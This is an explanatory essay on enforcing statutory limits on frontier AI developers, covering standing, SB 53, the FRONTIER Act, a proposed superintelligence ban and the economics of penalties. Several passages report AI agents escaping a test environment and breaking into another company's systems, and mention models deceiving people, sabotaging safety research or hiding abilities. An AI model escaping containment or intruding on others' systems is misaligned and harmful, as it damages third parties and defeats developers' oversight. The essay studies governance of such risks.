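# Who should have standing to enforce statutory limits on frontier AI developers

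## What are the limits, and what does it mean to have standing?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a legal size threshold, commonly more than 10^26 computing operations. Legislators have begun to restrict how these companies may train, test, use and release such models. These statutory limits matter only if somebody can bring a breach before a body with the power to act on it.

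In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, after its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. He relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both are much older than the frontier AI safety statutes, which give private persons no general right to sue.

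### Four kinds of limit

One kind of limit requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds and use outside evaluators (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company chooses the thresholds and the tests, so it writes much of the rule that the state will later enforce against it, and its lawyers have a reason to promise little.

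Duties to report incidents leave the developer less discretion. Under SB 53, it has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escapes and breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer has to report it only if the incident meets another part of the definition, such as the model having deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

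Emergency powers restrict developers only once an official uses them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after an incident had occurred, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

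Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an outright ban on "artificial superintelligence", which they define as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty". Congress is unlikely to pass it, judging by the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A ban of this sort seems the simplest limit to state, but a breach may be the hardest to prove, because the enforcer must show what a system can do, ideally before the system does it.

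### From a skipped test to a judgment

Suppose Tarn, a fictional large developer, promises in its published framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and that Tarn will not release a model until the results are in. When a competitor is ahead, Tarn skips the test and releases its model. Nobody has been harmed. Anyone who wants to hold Tarn to its promise needs four things, and the claim can fail on any of them.

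The claimant must first have **standing**, the right of a particular person or body to have a court hear its claim. A judge can dismiss a claim for lack of standing without considering whether Tarn broke its commitment. Suppose a nurse in Fresno reads about the skipped test and sues in federal court. Federal courts require an injury in fact, meaning concrete, personal harm that has happened or is imminent. She shares her fear with everyone else in California, so the judge will probably dismiss the case. A rival developer that paid for its own test, came to market two months late and lost customers to Tarn has a stronger case for standing, because courts recognise lost sales as an injury.

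The rival still needs a **cause of action**, a legal rule that entitles this claimant to a judgment for this wrong. It has none here, because only the state attorney general may sue for the penalty under SB 53. A legislature can supply one by enacting a private right of action, a clause that lets private persons sue over a breach. SB 53 contains such a clause for a different wrong. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as a remedy for whistleblowers whose rights a developer has violated. If one of Tarn's safety engineers reports the skipped test to the attorney general and Tarn dismisses her for it, she can sue over the dismissal but not over the skipped test.

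*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American states govern their own use of AI, makes the same distinction. It separates an agency's duty, which runs through the chain of command, from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but its framework disclaims any enforceable right, so a resident who never received a notice cannot sue under it. The study covers government agencies rather than AI developers, but the distinction fits Tarn well enough, because Tarn owes a duty and the people it protects do not hold the matching right.

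Even the attorney general, who has both standing and a cause of action, could lose at this stage by failing to show a breach. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Tarn deleted the promise internally a week before the release and published the change a week after, it would argue that it complied with the framework in force. The attorney general would answer that the public version still contained the promise on the day of release. The statute does not settle which version binds a developer between the internal change and its publication.

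The **remedy** is what the court can order if the claimant wins. It may be money for the injured, a penalty paid to the state, or an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something). Under SB 53, the penalty for breaking one's own framework is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the smallest annual revenue that brings a developer under the duty. Tarn may be willing to pay that for a two-month lead. The penalty clause also doesn't authorize an order to run the test or withdraw the model, so the attorney general would have to find that authority in another law.

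Later drafters seem to have noticed how small the sum is. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's figure as up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated the missing test as a violation that continued for 100 days, Tarn would owe up to $100 million. But no remedy can undo some releases. If Tarn had put the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on the open internet, no judge could recall the copies.

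The last issue is **evidence**. Somebody has to prove that the test never took place, and most of the proof is inside Tarn. SB 53 helps a little. When Tarn releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved, and a materially false statement about its compliance is a separate violation. But Tarn may redact trade secrets, and the incident reports and employee reports that reach the state are exempt from California's public records law. The nurse and the rival would have to rely on the redacted summary and any leaks.

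The attorney general can do better, because he can demand documents before he sues. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and his complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Yet he told the court that the true extent of the violations was unknown and blamed the company's lack of transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A private claimant will usually be in a worse position, because private claimants in American courts generally get the other side's documents only after their claim has survived a first motion to dismiss.

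### The developer and the executive

The attorney general might instead receive the engineer's report, believe it, and do nothing. He may have few staff and bigger cases, or Tarn may employ a lot of voters. **Enforcement discretion**, the executive's freedom to decide which violations to pursue, ordinarily lets him decline to act for either reason, and he doesn't have to tell anyone outside his office which one it was.

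The executive (the branch of government that carries out the law) is then a second possible target for enforcement. It can fail by neglect, as here. The FRONTIER Act would leave room for that, because it would allow the Secretary of Commerce to halt a dangerous model but not require it. The present administration's attitude makes neglect a practical concern. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed AI company leaders' calls for a slower pace and described the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He was talking about new rules, though, not about ignoring existing ones.

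An official can also abuse a power, for instance by halting Tarn's model because Tarn's founder gave money to the other party. And the executive can breach a limit on its own power. The U.S. House of Representatives bill contains such a limit. Any federal officer, including the President, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. But officials have other tools. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act pointed out that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two models made by the developer Anthropic.

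A rule that works against Tarn may be useless against the government. Making the attorney general the sole enforcer is a defensible way to police companies, but a poor way to police the attorney general himself or, at the federal level, the president he answers to. Penalties also work less well against the government, because a fine on a federal department moves public money from one account to another, whereas a fine on Tarn hurts its owners. A claimant against the government needs an order that makes the official act or cancels what the official did.

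The natural claimant also depends on whether an official abuses or neglects the power to halt models. Tarn bears the loss from abuse and has every reason to sue. It has no reason to object to neglect, which leaves the people at risk in the same position as the nurse. The hearing in the FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. It is open to a developer under an order, so if the Secretary never issues one, nobody can get a hearing.

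### The body that decides

Who may bring a claim is a separate question from who decides it. A court cannot open a case against Tarn on its own initiative. It rules on the evidence the parties present, and its judgment binds them.

A regulator can write rules, inspect Tarn's records and open a case on its own initiative, for instance because a report looks thin. Its staff may include people who know what a proper biological weapons test involves. Standing in the court's sense hardly arises at that stage, since anybody can send a regulator a complaint. But the power to complain is weaker than the right to a hearing. Under SB 53, members of the public may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

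A **quasi-judicial body** hears evidence from both sides and decides cases under the law, as a court does, but sits outside the ordinary courts. Its members can be specialists, so the dispute over Tarn's model might come before a panel that includes an engineer and a biologist. Its independence depends on who appoints its members and who can overrule it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge a provisional order at a hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of proof. The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer and would have 30 days to decide the challenge, so the official who stopped the model would also rule on whether stopping it was justified. A federal court could review a final order, but it would consider only whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful and would not decide afresh how dangerous the model was.

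The table lists the possible enforcers. In the last column, "executive" means a government body that neglects, abuses or breaches a limit.

| Candidate enforcer | What it would do about a case like Tarn's | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Federal attorney general or department | Sue, or issue an order, for the United States | Developer |
| State attorney general | Sue on behalf of the state | Developer or executive |
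| Injured person | Sue over harm that he or she has suffered | Developer or executive |
| Any citizen | Bring a citizen suit, which a statute opens to private persons against a violator or a neglectful official | Developer or executive |
| Private person acting for the government | Bring a *qui tam* suit, which is the government's own claim, for a share of the money | Developer |
| Employee | Report the breach, or sue where a statute allows it | Developer |
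| Developer | Challenge an order that restricts its model | Executive |
| Independent agency, whose heads the executive cannot dismiss at will | Investigate and bring a case on its own initiative | Developer, and perhaps executive |

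## Who may enforce the frontier AI laws passed and proposed in the United States?

Government lawyers hold nearly all the power to act against a developer under the frontier AI laws that American legislatures have passed or are considering. California gives that power only to its attorney general. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give it to the U.S. Attorney General and to the attorneys general of states that ask to take part. Neither the California law nor the federal bill would let the nurse in Fresno or Tarn's rival sue over the skipped test.

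The table compares the main enacted and proposed laws. "Barred" means the text excludes private suits. "Not provided" means the text does not mention them. A private claimant can then still ask a judge to infer a right to sue, though American courts now seldom infer one.

| Law or bill | Who may enforce it | What they can obtain | Could a court stop training or release? | Private suits against developers |
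|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety duties (California, in force) | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Not under SB 53 alone | Barred for the penalty, not provided for other remedies |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties (federal bill) | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and an injunction | Yes, at least until the developer complies | Not provided |
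| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (federal bill) | US Attorney General | Up to $10 million per violation per day, an injunction, and prison for wilful violators | Yes | Not provided |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal bill) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and federal prosecutors | Up to 20 years in prison, and the "corporate death penalty" | The ban and the pause would apply without a court order | None in the sponsors' summary |
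| White House Accord (signed September 2026) | Nobody | Nothing | No | None |

### What California's attorney general can ask for

Under the safety provisions of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer owes a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow that framework. The penalty can be recovered in an action "brought only by the Attorney General".

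The word "only" applies to the penalty, so a private person can't collect that money. But the clause doesn't mention private suits for damages or an injunction, and the act elsewhere preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Someone injured by Tarn's model could still sue for negligence and might cite Tarn's breach of the framework as evidence of carelessness. The safety duties themselves give that person no new claim. A judge would probably infer from the single reference to the attorney general that the Legislature wanted no other enforcers.

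The Legislature seems to have deliberately omitted injunctions for breaches of the safety duties, because the same act details how an employee who has suffered retaliation can obtain one. The attorney general might instead seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful business practices, by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is such a practice. The developer would answer that the Legislature chose a capped penalty for these breaches and that the attorney general can't go beyond it by suing under a different law.

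The clause also leaves out some companies that the act regulates. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be penalized. A start-up that trained such a model with investors' money and earned $400 million would face no penalty under SB 53 for concealing an incident.

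Federal officials can narrow SB 53's reach without a new statute, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Pentagon had ordered Tarn's model for a date that left no time for the biological weapons test, Tarn might have a defence. For incident reports, the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then broke it would be violating California law, so the state's lawyers could end up enforcing a federal agency's rule.

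Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on the state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Illinois has a closely related statute, SB 315. The Los Angeles Times reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

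### Federal and state suits under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The House draft of 22 July would let the US Attorney General sue a developer for daily penalties and, unlike SB 53, for an injunction to make it comply. Among other duties, the developer would have to follow its own published framework, so a judge could order Tarn to have the outside laboratory run the test. It is less clear whether the judge could take the model off the market in the meantime. The argument for doing so is that Tarn promised to wait for the results and keeps breaking that promise for as long as the model is available without them.

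A registration rule gives courts a clearer power to stop training. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee, so a court could halt a training run by a developer that has not done so. But the statement covers ownership, offices and contact details, so Tarn could restart the run by filing it and paying the fee. To halt a model because it is dangerous, the government would need a separate emergency order, which only the Secretary of Commerce can issue.

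The federal penalties would extend to smaller developers than California's do, because any developer above the computing threshold could be penalized for breaking the transparency and reporting rules that apply to it. The federal definition of a "large" developer is also different, covering a company that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A well-funded laboratory with few customers would meet that test long before it reached the $500 million in annual revenue that California requires.

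State attorneys general could bring the same suits for the same remedies, but they would first have to opt in to receiving the reports that developers send to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would opt in under regulations that the bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write. An administration that wanted to keep the states out could delay those regulations. A state would reply that its right to opt in comes from the statute and doesn't depend on them. The text supports both readings, and Congress could settle the point by setting a deadline for the regulations, as the bill does for three of the Under Secretary's other sets of rules.

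A state that had opted in would have to notify the US Attorney General and provide a copy of the complaint before filing it, or at the time of filing if earlier notice wasn't feasible. The US Attorney General could then join the case, be heard on every issue, and file an appeal.

The two governments' cases could also collide. Suppose California sues Tarn in March over the skipped test, and the US Attorney General sues over the same violation in May. California's case stops on that violation while the federal case is pending, and the bill puts no time limit on the pause. If the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits, California can resume. Had the US Attorney General sued first, California could not have filed over that violation until the federal case was over. (In the July draft, the clause that bars new state suits over transparency refers, apparently by mistake, to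 the state's own power to sue. The matching clause on verification has the right reference.)

These rules reasonably protect a developer from fighting two governments over one breach, but they also mean a federal suit can shield it from the states. The states can proceed if the US Attorney General does nothing, but they have to wait if he files and then moves slowly. He might also settle for a small sum and have the court enter the settlement as a final judgment. Tarn would then argue that the judgment was a binding resolution, and California might never be able to resume its case. The bill gives a state no express right to object to such a settlement.

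The bill would do more to help states get evidence. Each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework, and the auditor would have to describe any material deviation. The developer would send a redacted copy of the audit report to the US Attorney General and to the states that had opted in. An honest audit of Tarn would reveal that the test was missing, even if nobody leaked it.

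These provisions give no private person a claim against a developer. A different federal bill would let private actors, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue developers over harm from defective design or a failure to warn, according to Sen. Blackburn's office.

### Inspectors who cannot sue

The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. This requirement would apply to a company that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would go beyond the yearly audit, which checks whether the developer keeps its promises, and judge whether those promises are good enough, meaning whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

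The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate.

Suppose a verifier tells Tarn to run the biological weapons test before any further release, and Tarn replies that it intends to do nothing. The verifier would call this inadequate, and Tarn would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary. But the bill itself does not require Tarn to run the test, and it lists no penalty for refusing. The Under Secretary might fill this gap, because her rules on verifiers must address "circumstances mandating corrective action". Otherwise the verifier could only report Tarn. It may refer violations to the US Attorney General and participating states,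 and it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would let the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General request the verifier's full report and supporting materials. It does not expressly give the states the same right. They would receive a redacted copy and could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. A state would therefore depend on a federal official for part of its evidence in a dispute with a developer that the federal government preferred to leave alone.

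Verifiers would also receive unusual protection from lawsuits. If a licensed verifier approved Tarn's safeguards and the model then caused a catastrophe, the verifier would be immune from claims over the loss under both federal and state law. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, so a company whose systems the model had destroyed would have no claim against the verifier. Those killed or injured, or their representatives, would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the verifier's documents until it had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. And a verifier that had followed the statute and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

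This is the only claim that the FRONTIER Act creates for injured people, and it is against the verifier, not the developer. The argument for immunity is that few organisations would agree to judge a model if one mistake could cost them $1 billion, and the scheme fails if nobody applies for a licence. The argument against it is that a verifier works for a developer that chose it, in a market with very few customers, and the prospect of a lawsuit would help keep it strict. If verifiers were immune, the Under Secretary would have to keep them strict instead. The bill obliges her to revoke the licence of a verifier that breaks its duties, but it sets no fine for one that lies in a report.

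### What would become of the state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers **preemption**, the displacement of state law by federal law. It would prevent states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. In its summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

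The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations created after the federal law passes, SB 53 would stay in force, which cannot be what the sponsors want. If it means obligations beyond those in federal law, a state might keep a rule that matches the federal one, such as the duty to publish a framework. The phrase "adopt or enforce" suggests that existing laws are at risk, since a bill aimed only at future laws would only need to forbid states from adopting them.

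California has a further argument for part of SB 53. The first of the three areas concerns the disclosure of a developer's safety policies, which covers a duty to publish a framework but arguably not a duty to comply with it. California could say that it is suing Tarn over the skipped test, and that no federal clause displaces the obligation to run it. Tarn would reply that the state cannot enforce a promise it can no longer demand. Tarn's argument seems somewhat stronger if California law is the only reason the framework exists, and weaker if the federal law requires one anyway.

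States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, and could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect children from it. Bonta's claims against OpenAI rest on public nuisance and unfair competition, so they would probably survive preemption. California's independent oversight law is more likely to be preempted, because section 9 covers outside audits that a state requires to reduce catastrophic risk.

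The states would give up their own frontier AI statutes and gain the right to sue under the federal one. A state without such a statute would clearly benefit, while California would both gain and lose. Its attorney general could obtain an injunction and daily penalties, but the US Attorney General could take over the case, and the California Legislature could not strengthen the duties being enforced.

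The preemption clause also covers more companies than the duties do, since it protects anybody who builds or trains an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. A developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of that computation would owe no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and section 9 would stop a state from requiring it to disclose catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary could not correct this by regulation, because the bill allows her to raise the thresholds but not to lower them.

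An outline of 19 November 2026 would revise the clause so that the federal rules become a "floor". A floor ordinarily allows states to add stricter duties, so California could keep SB 53 and enforce the federal law as well. The states' actual authority would depend on the final wording, especially on whether it preserves their own enforcement clauses along with their stricter duties.

### Who would enforce a ban?

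The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would rely far less on the developer's own promises. The bill introduced on 23 September 2026 is slightly narrower than the sponsors' first outline. The human-performance part of its definition now covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains, not those that merely match it, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement.

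The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause development of advanced AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold, until the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

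Requiring a charter makes a breach much easier to prove. An enforcer can show that Tarn has no charter by checking a register, whereas proving that Tarn has built a superintelligence might take years of expert argument. Tarn also has to persuade the department before it acts, so enforcement doesn't depend on someone noticing afterwards. This is the usual advantage of licensing, but it means that an honest developer with a harmless model has to wait too.

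The bill would also forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Among these, Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Evaluators can test for these abilities now, but not for superintelligence. Read literally, though, the ability to deceive humans could cover many existing systems, so the enforcer would have wide freedom to choose which offenders to pursue.

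The phrase "corporate death penalty" usually means forcing a company to dissolve or revoking its charter. Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms for individuals with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Only federal prosecutors could bring the criminal charges. The sponsors describe a board of experts to advise the department, but they describe no enforcement role for states, private citizens or employees.

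The strictest of these limits would therefore depend more on the executive than the weakest do. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. If Congress passed the ban over his objections, his appointees would run the department and decide whom to prosecute. The pause offers some protection, because a president who left the department's posts empty would prolong it, and development would remain unlawful. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a dangerous model stays on the market if the Secretary of Commerce does not act. A developer that expected no prosecution might continue anyway, though its lawyers, lenders and insurers would have to consider what the next president's prosecutors might do.

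### Agreements without an enforcer

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, the president signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers can decline to take part without breaking the law.

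Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). But it has no legal force, so if a signatory dismissed its auditor, no attorney general, state or citizen could ask a court to enforce the accord. Casar objects to voluntary commitments because a company sets them by its own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

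A signatory that lied about keeping its promises might still be liable under state law. If a large developer announced that an external auditor was checking its safeguards when it had hired none, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 for the false announcement but could not make the company hire an auditor.

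## Why not leave enforcement to the government alone?

American legislatures have mostly chosen public enforcement for frontier AI, in which government bodies act against violators. American law has long relied on both public enforcement and private enforcement, in which people outside government sue. Engstrom, in the *Yale Law Journal*, quotes the law professor John Coffee's observation that other legal systems leave to public agencies much of what American law leaves to private litigants. A legislature that reserves its penalties for an attorney general is therefore making a choice, and California's choice has had an early test.

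### A complaint that nobody had to answer

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching it. The week before, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own published framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

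OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

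OpenAI's defence seems weakest on timing, because a company that finds its own promise unclear can rewrite it before a release. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. That argument would count for less in court, because the attorney general would have to prove the breach unless the framework itself required OpenAI to rule out autonomy.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, but over the Hugging Face break-in and under older laws.

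The Midas Project achieved a fair amount without standing. It compared a published promise with a release and got OpenAI to state publicly how it reads its own framework, a position the company would find awkward to abandon later. But the group could not demand the results of the substitute tests, ask a judge what the framework meant, or even make the attorney general issue a refusal. A developer with similar wording in its own framework still has no ruling on whether OpenAI's reading is right.

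### Is the penalty larger than the gain?

Suppose the Midas Project could have sued for the penalty. Whether that would have changed OpenAI's behaviour depends partly on a simple sum. A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach.

In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) give the example of a thief who takes property worth $10 and has a 1% chance of paying a $1,000 fine. The expected fine is $10, which is just enough to deter the theft.

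SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running above $47 billion a year. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put the figure above $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation, in about eight minutes.

It is fairer to compare the penalty with the profit from the breach than with the company's revenue. Suppose Tarn has the same $65 billion in annual revenue, and skipping the biological weapons test gives it a two-month lead that earns an extra $100 million in profit. That profit is a little under 1% of its revenue over the two months. The table assumes that a court finds one violation and imposes the maximum penalty.

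| Type of penalty | Most that Tarn could owe | Chance of punishment needed to deter Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation, as in SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $1 million a day for 60 days, as in the FRONTIER Act | $60 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $1 million a day for 200 days | $200 million | Above 50% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | Above about 5% |

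The daily penalty helps less than it seems to, because the gain may also grow daily. If the untested model keeps earning Tarn an extra $1.7 million a day, a fine of $1 million a day will never exceed that gain. The penalty works better if the advantage fades after two months, because each further day then adds to the fine without earning Tarn anything extra, which gives it a reason to run the test late rather than never.

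A penalty based on revenue grows with the developer's sales, but it can be too small for a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. A 3% penalty on a company with $50 million in revenue would be only $1.5 million. A legislature could address this by also setting a fixed minimum.

This calculation leaves out lost customers, embarrassment and any wish Tarn's managers have to obey the law, which may matter more than $1 million. But it shows that giving more people the right to seek SB 53's penalty would do little by itself, because the fine is too small to deter Tarn even if Tarn is certain to pay it. A private claimant who could get an injunction would worry Tarn more than one who could collect the fine.

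### Large fines and too many claimants

A legislature might respond by raising the fine and letting private claimants collect it. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed something like this for law enforcement in general. Under their proposal, private enforcers would keep the whole fine when they won and pay the defendant's legal costs when they lost.

Landes and Posner argued that this would produce too much enforcement. Catching offenders is expensive, so a government can save money by catching a few and fining them heavily. But if private enforcers can collect those heavy fines, they will compete for them and keep spending as long as the fines cover their costs, catching more offenders than is worth the expense. In Tarn's case, a 3% fine deters the breach even if the chance of punishment is only slightly above 5%. If anyone could collect the $1.95 billion fine, law firms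 might spend hundreds of millions looking for breaches that occasional government inspections would have deterred anyway.

This result assumes that enforcers seek profit, that offenders respond to the expected fine, and that private and public enforcers face the same costs. Landes and Posner also compared private enforcement with an ideally run public enforcer, and said that the comparison did not establish a case for real public enforcers.

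The theory fits SB 53 badly. A case that depends on expert evidence about model testing could easily cost more than $1 million, so few people would bring one for the money. A group like the Midas Project might still sue because it cares about safety, but the theory doesn't account for that motive. Over-enforcement would become a serious worry if the fine were a share of turnover, since suing any of the few frontier developers could then be extremely lucrative.

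Landes and Posner's account of where private enforcement works is more useful here. The victim of a broken contract or a car crash usually knows who is responsible, so nobody has to spend much to find the offender. Tax evasion is easy to hide and has no particular victim, and governments mostly pursue such offences themselves. Landes and Posner thought their theory might explain this pattern, but they did not claim that public enforcement is more efficient for these offences. Tarn's skipped test is closer to tax evasion because an outsider may never learn that the test didn't happen, even though everyone knows who made the model.

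Giving claimants only part of the fine would limit their reward, but both sides could then profit from a private deal. If a claimant were due 10% of a $1.95 billion penalty, or $195 million, Tarn could offer $300 million to drop the case. The claimant would receive $105 million more, Tarn would save $1.65 billion, and the public would get nothing. A court or government lawyer would therefore have to approve settlements.

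### Waiting for the harm

These suits are about whether a developer broke a rule. The law could instead let injured people sue after a disaster and rely on the threat of damages to keep developers careful. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this kind of liability with regulation that controls risks in advance. He considered who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that create major health or environmental hazards.

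Tarn's engineers understand its model better than any official does, which favours liability over regulation. Cost also favours liability. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because a court examines a company's conduct only if harm occurs. For a rare catastrophe, though, this means that nobody examines the company's conduct until after the catastrophe has happened.

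Developers' limited ability to pay is a strong argument on the other side. Suppose Tarn's assets are worth $500 billion, and the untested model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but Tarn's expected liability is only $500 million because it can lose no more than it owns. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save society ten times that much in expected harm. Frontier developers can easily pay a fine for skipping a test, but none could pay for the worst disasters that the test guards against.

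That supports rules that apply before any harm, but it doesn't settle who should enforce them, because a private claimant can enforce such rules as well as a state can. It also leaves a role for liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that regulation alone does not reduce risk by the right amount, because regulators lack knowledge, and that combining it with liability is generally better. A state should therefore keep ordinary negligence claims alongside its safety statute.

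### The case for government alone

A single public enforcer can apply one interpretation of the rules to everyone. Private groups choose cases that suit their own interests, and judges without technical expertise may give conflicting rulings. But the Midas Project's complaint shows that a single enforcer can also say nothing, which leaves developers without guidance. Appeals courts can resolve conflicting rulings, but they can't clarify the law if nobody sues.

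Private suits could also make developers promise less. Stephenson (2005) describes how nursing homes helped write rules for their industry, which private claimants then used as the basis for fraud cases. Fearing the same, a frontier developer's lawyers could cut any sentence from its framework that might lead to a lawsuit. This is a good reason not to let everyone sue over voluntary promises, but a weaker objection to suits over duties the legislature wrote itself, since a developer can't delete those.

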